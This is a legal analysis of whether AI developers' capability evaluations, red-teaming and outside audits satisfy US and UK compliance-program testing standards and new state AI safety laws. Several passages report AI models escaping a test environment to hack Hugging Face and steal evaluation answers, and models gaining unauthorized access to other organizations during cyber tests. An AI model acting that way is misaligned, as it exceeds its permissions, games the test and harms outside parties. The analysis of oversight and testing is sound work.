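# Dangerous-capability evaluations and third-party audits as compliance testing

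## How compliance programs matter in a prosecution, and how AI developers test their models

A compliance program consists of the policies, controls, people and checks with which a company tries to prevent and detect crime in its business. Banks have them to catch money laundering, for example, and exporters have them to keep sales staff from bribing foreign officials. When US prosecutors investigate a company, they examine its program, including whether anyone periodically tested it. Developers of advanced AI models also run many tests, but mostly on the models themselves. They check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, they try to defeat their own safeguards, and they let outside bodies and government institutes examine part of this work. A developer under criminal investigation would have good reason to present all this as proof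 that it had a working compliance program.

### How a company becomes guilty of a crime

A company can act only through people, so US courts can convict it for what its directors, officers, employees and agents do. This doctrine is called *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, a chapter of the manual that federal prosecutors follow, lists two things the government must prove: that the person acted within the scope of their duties, and that they intended, at least in part, to benefit the company.

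Courts read both conditions broadly. A company can be liable even if the employee acted mainly out of self-interest, as long as helping the company was one of the motives. The company doesn't need to have made money from the crime. In *United States v. Automated Medical Laboratories* (1985), the company argued that a subsidiary's employee had broken the law out of personal ambition. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the company's conviction because the employee's advancement depended on the company doing well and avoiding trouble with the Food and Drug Administration.

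A compliance program is therefore usually no defense. The U.S. Department of Justice tells its prosecutors that a case may be viable even if the company had a policy against the exact conduct at issue. In *United States v. Ionia Management* (2009), another appeals court refused to make prosecutors prove that a ship management company, whose crew had dumped oily waste at sea, lacked effective policies for deterring and detecting crime. But the court said a program can be evidence that the employee was acting outside the scope of the job.

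Read literally, this would make a large company guilty whenever one employee broke the law partly to benefit the company. Prosecutors have wide discretion and do not charge every such company. A compliance program's practical value comes mostly from its effect on how they use that discretion.

### Where the program counts

Lawyers use "credit" for any benefit a company gets from its compliance program, whether that is no charge, a milder resolution, a lower fine, or no outside monitor. A company can earn credit at three points.

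A compliance program first matters when prosecutors decide whether to charge the company. The Justice Department lists eleven factors for them to weigh, including the seriousness of the offense, how widespread the wrongdoing was, the company's past record and its willingness to cooperate. One factor is how adequate and effective the compliance program was at the time of the offense and is at the time of the charging decision. Another is any work the company has done since the offense to build or improve a program. The department doesn't assign weights to the factors. It advises that no single factor will be decisive in most cases, but that a sufficiently serious offense may warrant prosecution regardless of the other factors. A developer with an excellent program could therefore still face charges over a catastrophe. It also could not sue to enforce the guidance, because the department states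 that the principles create no legal rights.

Prosecutors who neither drop a case nor seek a conviction can settle it in two ways. In a deferred prosecution agreement, they file a charge but postpone prosecuting it while the company meets conditions. In a non-prosecution agreement, they file nothing as long as the company keeps its promises. The U.S. Department of Justice wants these agreements to record the state of the compliance program at the time of the crime and at the time of the deal. Prosecutors in its Criminal Division judge the program using the department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), known as the ECCP. They ask whether the program is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith and with enough resources, and whether it works in practice. Their answers affect the form of the resolution, the size of any penalty and the compliance duties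 the company must take on.

One such duty is to accept a monitor, an outsider who oversees the company's compliance for a period. Testing can help a company avoid a monitor, because prosecutors deciding whether to impose one consider whether the company has tested its improved controls to show that they would prevent or detect similar misconduct in future.

Finally, a compliance program can also affect a convicted company's sentence. Under the US Sentencing Guidelines, which the judge consults, an effective program can reduce the fine by lowering a points total called the culpability score. The program must have been in place at the time of the misconduct to count toward this reduction, whereas prosecutors also give weight to what a company built afterwards. If a developer began serious testing only after an incident, that testing could therefore count in its favor with prosecutors but would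 help much less at sentencing.

A crime does not by itself prove that a company's compliance program was bad. The U.S. Department of Justice allows prosecutors to credit a program that devoted appropriate attention and resources to the highest risks, even if it failed to prevent a particular violation. This matters to AI developers because no known method of testing or safeguarding a model rules out every harmful use.

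### What AI developers and outside evaluators do

Most of the testing follows the developer's safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a given level, called a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine of them. In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it can meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, for instance because it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI must have safeguards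 even during development. Companies began publishing these policies voluntarily in 2023, but California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. These evaluations test whether the model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. The developer's own staff usually run them, sometimes with hired specialists. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes several that Anthropic ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic used uplift trials to assess how much novices benefited from access to the model. It also measured how well the model could automate some of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how accurately the model answered a public set of biology research questions.

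Such a test can itself do damage. In July 2026 OpenAI was assessing its most advanced models when they escaped the test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), they were trying to steal the answers to the evaluation. Hugging Face counted tens of thousands of automated actions in the attack.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail. When the target is a safeguard, testers assume that the model could do harm and test whether the protections hold. Developers use their own staff, hire contractors, or offer rewards to the public. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that 183 outside participants had spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype filter. They were looking for a single technique that would make the model answer all ten questions on a forbidden list, and none found one. Of the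 practices described here, red-teaming is the closest to what compliance officers call control testing, which checks whether a safeguard or procedure works as designed.

In a risk report, a developer draws the evidence together and argues how much risk its models pose at a given date. In October 2025, for example, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 might, of its own accord, sabotage its users' work in ways that could later contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic judged this risk to be very low but not completely negligible. Such a report presents the developer's own case, based on evidence the developer chose.

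Outside examinations of AI developers and their models go by several names and differ widely in the access they involve. A third-party assessment is any examination of a model or company by an outside body, whatever its access or terms. Researchers at RAND, a US policy research institute, carried out one in 2024. They had teams plan a biological attack, some with the help of a language model and some with only the internet, and expert judges found no statistically significant difference between the plans. RAND could do this without inspecting anything inside the company that made the model.

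An audit is narrower, in that an outside body uses non-public information to check a company's claims and practices against stated criteria. One existing form is certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization. Anthropic obtained this certification in January 2025 from the firm Schellman. The auditor examines whether the company has and follows the management processes that the standard requires, but does not assess whether its models could help build a weapon.

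Finally, some governments have their own testers, here called safety institutes. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2024, under earlier names, the two jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They examined its biological, cyber and software abilities and how well its safeguards held. Anthropic gave them access voluntarily.

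### The question, and why the fit is awkward

It is unclear whether these practices amount to periodic testing and independent review of a compliance program, partly because the two kinds of test have different purposes. A compliance program exists to prevent and detect crime in the company's business, usually crime by its employees. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a product can do, and a model's ability to explain a pathogen is not in itself a crime.

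Still, AI developers' tests resemble parts of a compliance program. Prosecutors start with how a company identified and assessed its risks, and a capability evaluation is a form of risk assessment. Red-teaming tests a control, and an audit of whether a developer followed its own safety framework is much like a program review. The U.S. Department of Justice has also told prosecutors to ask how a company assesses the impact of AI on its ability to comply with criminal laws, and how it reduces the potential for deliberate or reckless misuse of the technology, including by insiders. The department wrote these questions for any company that uses AI in its business, and they are quite relevant to AI developers.

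How much a test matters in a prosecution depends largely on whether it relates to the misconduct that occurred. A thorough biological-weapons evaluation, for example, would do little to help a developer whose executives had lied to investors.

### No prosecution has tested it

No prosecutor appears to have charged an AI developer in a case that would answer the question. The closest U.S. example is in Florida, where Attorney General James Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026, after prosecutors read the chat logs between ChatGPT and the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The legal theory is that someone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as responsible as the person who commits it (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI called the shooting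 a tragedy and denied responsibility (Fortune, 2026).

The Florida prosecutors subpoenaed ordinary compliance records from OpenAI: its policies and internal training materials on users who threaten to harm others or themselves, its policies on cooperating with law enforcement and reporting crimes, the dates on which any of these changed, and organizational charts. The list in the announcement includes no capability evaluations, red-teaming results or outside assessments. State prosecutors work under state law and have no duty to follow the federal department's guidance, so even a conviction would settle little about the ECCP. Rohrer (2026) reported in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* that by late September Uthmeier had a civil suit against OpenAI under way, while the criminal investigation had not gone beyond examining possible charges.

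The attack on Hugging Face would make a better test case, because it arose from an evaluation. Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards that its models had also gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) asked in *AI Gone Rogue* whether such incidents could expose a company to liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute. The obstacle is intent, because hacking law presupposes a human who meant to break in, as Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* Some legal experts expect any criminal investigation to face an extremely high burden, according to Tucker (2026) in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*. Mills (2026) reported in mid-October, in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, that nobody had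 filed criminal charges over OpenAI's agents.

California instead filed a civil suit. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape in the preceding weeks. If a prosecutor ever brought a case on the same facts, OpenAI's testing could count against it as well as for it, because a company that has measured a dangerous ability can hardly claim it didn't know about it.

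In May 2026, Paris prosecutors asked judges to place Elon Musk, his AI company xAI and the social network X under formal investigation. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) describes a probe into alleged abuse of algorithms and fraudulent data. The US guidance has no force in this case because it falls under French law.

Legislators may bring a test case closer. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators from both parties pushed at the end of September 2026 for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that Uthmeier has proposed legislation with heavy fines, payments to victims and monitorships for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. For now, there is no charge, settlement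 or sentence to go by, so the answer has to be reasoned from the department's guidance, the statutes that require testing, and comparable cases in other industries.

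## What prosecutors mean by periodic testing and review

The legal standard comes from Section 8B2.1 of the US Sentencing Guidelines and from the ECCP. Section 8B2.1 lists the minimum features of an effective compliance program, and judges apply it when they sentence a company. The ECCP quotes that section repeatedly and turns it into questions for a company under investigation. Neither text defines "periodic", "testing" or "independent", so readers have to infer what the words mean from how the drafters used them.

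### The minimum in the Sentencing Guidelines

Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), a chapter of its Guidelines, a company must exercise due diligence to prevent and detect crime, and must promote a culture of ethical conduct and respect for the law, to have an effective program. The chapter divides this rule into seven requirements, including written standards, board oversight, training and discipline.

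Subsection (b)(5) covers testing. It requires the company to take reasonable steps to ensure that people follow the program, including "monitoring and auditing to detect criminal conduct", and to evaluate periodically how effective the program is. Auditing and evaluating are separate tasks. An exporter that checks last year's shipments for illegal sales is auditing, but it may not learn from this whether its screening system works. To evaluate the program, it could send a fake order from a banned buyer through the system and see whether the system stops it.

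Subsection (c) adds a periodic assessment of the risk of crime. The company considers how serious the possible crimes are, how likely they are in its line of business, and its own history, and then adjusts the program. The Commission says, for example, that a company whose salespeople can set prices needs procedures against price-fixing, and one whose salespeople can describe a product's important characteristics needs procedures against fraud. The fraud example fits AI developers rather well, since their staff describe their models' abilities and safeguards to customers, investors and officials.

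After a company finds a crime, subsection (b)(7) requires it to respond appropriately and to prevent similar crimes, changing the program if necessary.

| What the company must do | Provision | When | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor and audit to detect crime | (b)(5)(A) | No interval given | Not specified |
| Evaluate whether the program is effective | (b)(5)(B) | "Periodically" | Not specified |
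| Assess the risk of crime | (c) | "Periodically" | Not specified |
| Report to the board on the program | (b)(2)(C), note 3 | Typically at least once a year | The person who runs the program day to day |
| Respond to a crime and reassess the program | (b)(7), note 6 | After detecting the crime | Not specified; an outside adviser is optional |

The only fixed interval is the yearly report to the board, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission qualified even that with "typically". The company sets its own schedule for everything else and must be able to defend it as reasonable. What is reasonable depends partly on the company's size. The Commission expects a large organization to have more formal operations and to spend more, while a small one may use existing staff instead of hiring separate compliance people. A startup with thirty employees could perhaps rely on informal checks, but a leading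 AI developer could not.

All these duties concern crimes for which the company would be liable through its agents. The Commission defines an agent as an individual authorized to act on the company's behalf. That definition excludes a stranger who uses a chatbot to plan an attack and, on an ordinary reading, software that the industry calls an "AI agent".

So a developer that has tested only how outsiders might misuse its model has not evaluated its compliance program in the Guidelines' sense. It would need to connect the test to a crime its own staff could commit, such as lying about the model's safeguards or knowingly releasing the model in breach of a criminal law.

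### What prosecutors ask

The ECCP covers "Continuous Improvement, Periodic Testing, and Review" in its section on whether a compliance program works in practice. The U.S. Department of Justice tells prosecutors to consider whether the company has made meaningful efforts to review its program and keep it from going stale, because a company's business, its customers, the law and industry standards all change. The department mentions that some companies survey employees or conduct periodic audits, and accepts that the nature and frequency of these checks may depend on the company's size and complexity.

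Many of the questions are about the specific misconduct. On internal audit, prosecutors ask what types of audit would have found it, whether the company carried them out, what they showed, and how management and the board followed up. On control testing, they ask whether the company had reviewed and audited its program in the area where the misconduct occurred, and how it reports test results and tracks the resulting fixes. They also ask more generally how the company decides where and how often to audit, how often it examines high-risk areas, and how it measures whether the program is succeeding.

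The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how these questions would apply to an AI developer. If a prosecutor treated the escape of OpenAI's models from their test environment as misconduct, the relevant audit would cover whether that environment was properly sealed off, who could change its settings, and who watched the logs. The prosecutor would ask whether anyone had done such an audit and whether there had been earlier chances to catch the problem, as California's lawsuit already alleges there were.

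"Testing" in the ECCP usually means trying out a control to see whether it works. Prosecutors ask, for example, whether a company periodically tests its employee hotline for reporting wrongdoing, such as by tracking a report from start to finish. If a company uses data analytics in compliance, prosecutors also ask how it measures the accuracy, precision or recall of its models. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real problems, and recall is the share of real problems that the model flags. AI developers can measure the same things for the filters that screen users' requests.

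The U.S. Department of Justice sets out its most demanding reading of "periodic" in the part on risk assessment, where it has prosecutors ask whether a company's periodic review is only a "snapshot" in time or draws on continuous access to operational data. A developer that tests a model once, just before release, has only a snapshot. Its position would be stronger if it also used what it learned from monitoring the model in use, and changed its policies and controls in response to the findings.

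Reviews should also cover other companies' failures, because prosecutors ask whether a company adapts its program in response to misconduct at companies facing similar risks. After the Hugging Face attack, any developer that runs cybersecurity tests on advanced models would struggle to explain why it hadn't rechecked its own test environment.

### The questions about AI, and which guidance is in force

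The U.S. Department of Justice added questions about AI to the ECCP in September 2024. If a company uses AI in its commercial operations or compliance program, prosecutors ask whether it monitors and tests the technology to see that it works as intended and in line with the company's code of conduct. They also ask how quickly the company can detect and correct AI decisions that are inconsistent with its values, whether controls ensure that people use the technology only for its intended purposes, and what baseline of human decision-making the company uses to assess the AI.

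Here the test is of the technology itself, which brings the ECCP closer to what AI developers do, but it fits only partly. A model that correctly explains how to grow a pathogen may be working exactly as intended, so a test of that ability does not show whether it is. Tests of whether the model refuses dangerous requests, whether a filter holds up under attack, or whether an AI agent stays within its permissions show this much better.

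The question also refers to companies that *use* AI. A developer could argue that selling access to a model is use in its commercial operations, and most developers also use their own models internally. The ECCP's definition of AI would cover these models, because it includes any system that learns from data and improves.

The 2024 text still seems to be the current general version. *Key Updates to the DOJs Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (Good, Dunn and Wykowska, 2024) traces the document to 2017 and notes that companies also use it to judge how the department might see them. The 2024 version was still guiding assessments in April 2026, according to *Despite reduced enforcement, strong compliance programs remain essential* (2026), an article by the consultancy Forensic Risk Alliance. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* reports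 that the department's March 2026 enforcement policy left its expectations of compliance programs unchanged.

Since then the department has set up a new Fraud Division, whose prosecutors may not follow the ECCP because it is a Criminal Division document. MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations* reports that a memo tells them to follow the department's broader policies on corporate enforcement. The Sentencing Guidelines have changed little on this subject. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), in force since November 1, raised the amounts in the fine table for companies to account for inflation.

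On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) also announced guidance specific to AI, a memorandum that prosecutors will use to evaluate compliance programs at companies that "develop, deploy, or use" super intelligence. Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect from SI compliance* (2026) explains that this is the department's term for advanced AI. The word "develop" removes the argument over whether an AI developer counts as a user.

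In the announcement, Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the department's task force on the subject, says the public is better protected when companies limit what AI agents are authorized to do, monitor their effects in real time and "welcome independent testing". This is the clearest official encouragement of outside testing so far, but the announcement mentions no consequence for a company that declines. Another official, Stanley Woodward, says the aim is to help companies adopt the technology safely and to make the department's assessments more predictable.

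### Whether the reviewer must be independent

Some compliance specialists say the law already requires outside review. Jeffrey Miller argues on the legal website JD Supra that professional standards allow only people without a conflict of interest to perform an audit, and that companies therefore need periodic assessments by external experts. He adds that the U.S. Attorneys' Manual (now the Justice Manual) requires independent assessments, citing its instruction that prosecutors consider a company's efforts to implement an adequate and effective program or to improve an existing one.

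That instruction does not support the conclusion. It concerns whether the company has a good program and has tried to improve it, and does not specify who should carry out the review. Miller may well be right that a prosecutor would trust an outsider's report more than the company's own, but that is a point about evidence, not a legal requirement. The table above shows the same gap in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's Guidelines, which mention an outside professional adviser only as something a company may use after a crime to help it assess and modify the program.

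Independence does appear in the prosecutors' guidance, but mostly as a quality of people inside the company. The U.S. Department of Justice applies it to three groups:

- Investigators. Prosecutors ask how the company ensures that its investigations are independent, objective, properly conducted and properly documented.
- Internal auditors. Their function should have enough standing to ensure that it is independent and accurate.
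- Compliance staff. They should have enough autonomy from management, for example through direct access to the board or its audit committee. Prosecutors ask whether senior managers sit in on those meetings, and who decides the pay and promotion of compliance staff.

In all of these, the people doing the checking should not depend on the people they check. An employee can meet that test, and so could an AI developer's own evaluation team if it reported to the board and the executive in charge of product launches had no say over its pay. An outside firm could fail it, for instance if it got most of its income from the developer. So the ECCP gives prosecutors a reason to look at reporting lines and financial ties, whether the tester is an employee or an outside firm.

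When a company outsources compliance work, prosecutors ask why, who oversees the outside firm, how much access the firm has to company information, and how the company has checked that the arrangement works. The question about access is relevant to AI because an evaluator who can only send prompts to a finished model sees far less than one who can also read the developer's internal test results.

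The clearest case of required outside review is the independent compliance monitor. The U.S. Department of Justice has a separate section in its Justice Manual on the use of monitors in corporate resolutions. But a company gets a monitor only as part of a settlement, and even then the government does some of the checking. Appel (2026), in *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo*, reports that the department's Corporate Enforcement Section will oversee how companies comply with criminal resolutions.

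Neither the Guidelines nor the ECCP generally requires an effective program to have an outside auditor. A developer with no third-party assessments could still qualify, but it would have to show that its internal reviewers were free to report bad news.

### When a program misses a crime

The U.S. Sentencing Commission states in section 8B2.1(a) that failing to prevent or detect the offense "does not necessarily mean" that the program is not generally effective. If a single crime did prove a program ineffective, no company could ever earn credit. The ECCP quotes the same sentence but leaves out the word "necessarily", which makes the rule sound more generous than it is. Under the actual wording, a judge may still treat the failure as evidence against the program.

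The rule protects a company best when its program has a track record of preventing or detecting other misconduct, which prosecutors consider. If the program uncovered the crime in time for the company to fix the problem and report it, the U.S. Department of Justice tells prosecutors to see this as a strong sign that the program was working. An AI developer whose monitoring caught an escaping agent within minutes would be much better placed than one that learned of the escape from the victim.

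Repeated misconduct weakens the protection because, according to the Commission's commentary, a recurrence of similar misconduct casts doubt on whether the company took reasonable steps. "Similar" means similar in nature, whether or not the earlier conduct broke the same law. If a court regarded one escape from a test environment as misconduct, a second would be hard to excuse, even if the model used a different technique and attacked a different kind of target.

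An AI evaluation that missed a capability would not by itself show that a compliance program was ineffective. Prosecutors would ask whether the method was reasonable when the company chose it, and what the company did once it learned of the weakness. After the offense, they look for an honest analysis of the root cause and for changes that address it.

### How voluntary testing could become a minimum

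US developers adopted most of their safety tests voluntarily, but a rule in the Guidelines commentary could make those tests matter even for a developer that never agreed to them. In deciding what a company must do to meet each requirement, a judge considers "applicable industry practice" and the standards called for by any applicable government regulation. Under note 2(B), a company's failure to "incorporate and follow" either one weighs against a finding that its program was effective.

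Prosecutors could argue that skipping dangerous-capability evaluations counts against a developer's compliance program. Most leading developers run these tests and publish policies about them, so the practice is common in the industry, and the developer knew of it and chose not to follow it. This argument would not require a statute, but laws that require testing would strengthen it because they fall under the regulatory half of the rule.

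The ECCP gives the argument some support. In its notes, the U.S. Department of Justice lists resources on similar topics, including the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary framework published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops technical standards. A prosecutor who wanted to know what good practice looks like would find the framework there.

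A developer would have decent answers. The rule covers only *applicable* practice, and the program is meant to prevent crime. If the charge were bribery, the industry's practices in testing for biological risk would be irrelevant. The developer could also argue that there is no settled practice, because companies test for different things, at different times and with different methods. A prosecutor might then be able to prove only a very general custom, such as testing for severe risks before release. Even a proven failure to follow industry practice only weighs against the company, and the judge can still find the program effective.

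The words "incorporate and follow" create a separate risk for developers that have safety frameworks. If a company publishes a policy and then skips a promised test to meet a launch date, it has incorporated the practice without following it, and its own framework would be evidence against it.

One weakness of the rule is that the minimum it sets can fall as well as rise, because it depends on what companies actually do. If the leading developers all cut back an expensive test in the same year, a company that dropped it would be in line with industry practice. Regulation can stop this, since a company must meet any regulatory standards that apply to it, whatever its competitors do.

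### Monitoring and review in British law

A compliance program can do more for a company in the United Kingdom, where it is a complete defense to some offenses. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if a person associated with it pays a bribe to win business for it, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent this. Since September 2025, large organizations have also been liable when an associated person commits fraud for their benefit, unless they had reasonable prevention procedures or it was reasonable to have none. The company has to prove the defense.

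Monitoring and review is the last of six principles in both the Ministry of Justice's guidance on bribery and the Home Office's guidance on fraud. Much as in the American texts, companies should check whether their procedures work, learn from investigations and improve what is weak. The Home Office also warns that a court may reject the defense if the company did not keep its risk assessment under review.

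Outside review is again optional. The Ministry of Justice suggests that companies consider external verification, but cautions that certification does not necessarily make their procedures adequate. The same caution seems right for an AI developer that holds an ISO 42001 certificate for its management processes.

The Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major fraud and bribery, revised its guidance on compliance programs in November 2025 to reflect the new fraud offense. Its prosecutors consider a company's program when deciding whether to charge the company, whether and on what terms to offer it a deferred prosecution agreement, and whether it has a defense. Like American prosecutors, they want to know how the program works in practice, and written policies alone will not satisfy them.

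These offenses cover bribery and fraud, not hacking or help with a weapon. They would matter most to an AI developer if its staff had deceived customers or investors, for instance about safety test results. The useful evidence would then be a procedure for checking public statements against those results before publication.

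## Statutes and codes that require evaluations or audits

If a company ignores an applicable regulation, a US judge can count that against its compliance program. Several regulations now deal with the testing of advanced AI models. California, New York and Illinois have each passed one, and the European Union began enforcing its own in August 2026. A federal bill is before Congress. Six companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026.

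These statutes and codes create three kinds of duty, and a developer can meet one without meeting the others. A duty to test requires the developer to find out what its model can do. A duty to disclose requires it to report whether it tested, what it found and whether outsiders took part. A duty to undergo an audit requires it to let an outside body check its conduct against stated criteria.

| Text | Duty to test | Duty to disclose | Outside check | Status, December 2026 |
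|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Only as the developer's own framework provides | Yes, to the public and partly to the state | None | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California, with faster incident reports | None | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much as in California | Yes, including a redacted audit report | Yearly audit of compliance | Audits start January 1, 2028 |
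| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes | Yes, mainly to the EU's AI Office | Outside evaluators test the model, with exceptions | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Through a framework that meets federal minimums | Yes | Yearly audit of compliance; for the largest developers, also a review of the framework | Bill, not law |
| White House Accord | Yes, in general terms | None | Outside assessment of controls | Voluntary |

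### California makes companies keep their own promises

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, and have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the statute, requires these companies to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets and assesses capability thresholds, applies safeguards, and reviews those assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also describe the company's approach to using third parties to assess risks and safeguards.

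The law covers only catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

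The statute does not prescribe tests, methods or pass marks. Each developer decides in its framework what to test for and how, and the law requires it to follow that framework. If the framework promises a biological-weapons evaluation before every release and the company skips one, it has broken the law and may owe a civil penalty. Developers therefore have some reason to write vague frameworks, since promising less leaves them with fewer legal obligations.

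A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and may amend it at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In principle, a developer could drop an expensive test, release a model, and explain the change a few weeks later. The omission might become apparent sooner, though, because the developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. That report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

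The public learns less about models that a company uses only internally. The developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. They might help a prosecutor show that a company knew about a danger before release, since they record what the company told the state and when.

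The company must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. An escape that injured nobody, like the one in July 2026, would probably count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls and thereby shown that the catastrophic risk was materially higher.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The same penalty applies to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A breach of SB 53 is not in itself a crime. In a criminal case about something else, the statute would matter mainly as a regulatory standard that the company should have met.

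A prosecutor who relies on industry practice instead could cite the legislature's finding that the major developers have already established safety frameworks as "an industry best practice". A developer without such a framework would find it hard to argue that the industry had no settled custom, although the finding doesn't cover any specific evaluation.

An earlier 2025 draft of the bill would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The audits would have started only in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law has no audit requirement. Late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and ended public disclosure of the internal-use assessments, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

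### How a developer could comply without any outside review

Suppose a large developer prefers to keep outsiders away from its models. Its framework states that its own staff test each new model for help with biological weapons and for autonomous hacking, and that it will bring in third parties when its head of safety thinks they would add something, but the head of safety never thinks so. Before each release, the staff run the tests, decide that the model is below every threshold, and summarize the results in the transparency report, which lists third-party involvement as "none". The company sends its quarterly summaries to the state and reviews its framework every year.

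Under the wording of SB 53, this developer has probably done everything required. The attorney general could argue that a policy of never using third parties isn't an "approach" to using them, but the statute sets no minimum level of use. The developer would face legal trouble if it had described its use of third parties as "extensive" when it used none.

Such a record has some value, because it proves that the company had a policy, followed it and told the truth about it. Prosecutors would still have reason to treat it with caution, since the tests themselves could have been poor.

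### New York follows California, and Illinois adds an audit

Governor Kathy Hochul thought New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposed broad duties without enough detail, so she agreed with the legislature to amend it before signing it in December 2025. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers replaced much of the text with language from California's law and adopted its definition of the models covered, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Large developers will have to implement, publish and adhere to a framework (Davis Polk, 2026).

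Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide that METR published for staff at AI companies, report that New York requires more detailed frameworks than California and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. New York also gives its Department of Financial Services broad authority to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could perhaps use that authority to specify what the statute leaves to developers, such as how thoroughly they must test.

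The RAISE Act does not require audits. A separate bill in the New York State Senate would require large developers to hire a third-party verifier each year. The verifier would report whether the developer had complied with its framework, list any lapses, and point out where the framework needed more clarity and detail.

Illinois was the first US state to enact an audit requirement. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026, with the support of Anthropic and OpenAI. The act covers companies of the same size as California's law and requires similar frameworks and transparency reports. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts it with the California, New York and European rules, under which regulators generally rely on developers' own assessments and disclosures.

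The audit duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, set out how it will work:

- Every year the developer must retain an independent third party with demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.
- The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls for compliance, following generally accepted auditing standards and best practices.
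- The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

A developer that fails to arrange the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Levi and colleagues suggest that companies consider a trial audit before 2028 to find problems early. A trial audit would also be useful evidence for a company under criminal investigation, provided the company had fixed the problems the auditor found.

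Of the state laws, this one comes closest to the review of a compliance program that prosecutors have in mind. An outsider examines internal controls on a fixed schedule and records the failures. But the auditor checks compliance with the Act, and most of what the Act requires is a framework that the developer designs itself. The secretive developer in the example above would have to let an auditor in, but the auditor could truthfully report that the developer had fully followed its framework, even though no outsider had ever tested one of its models.

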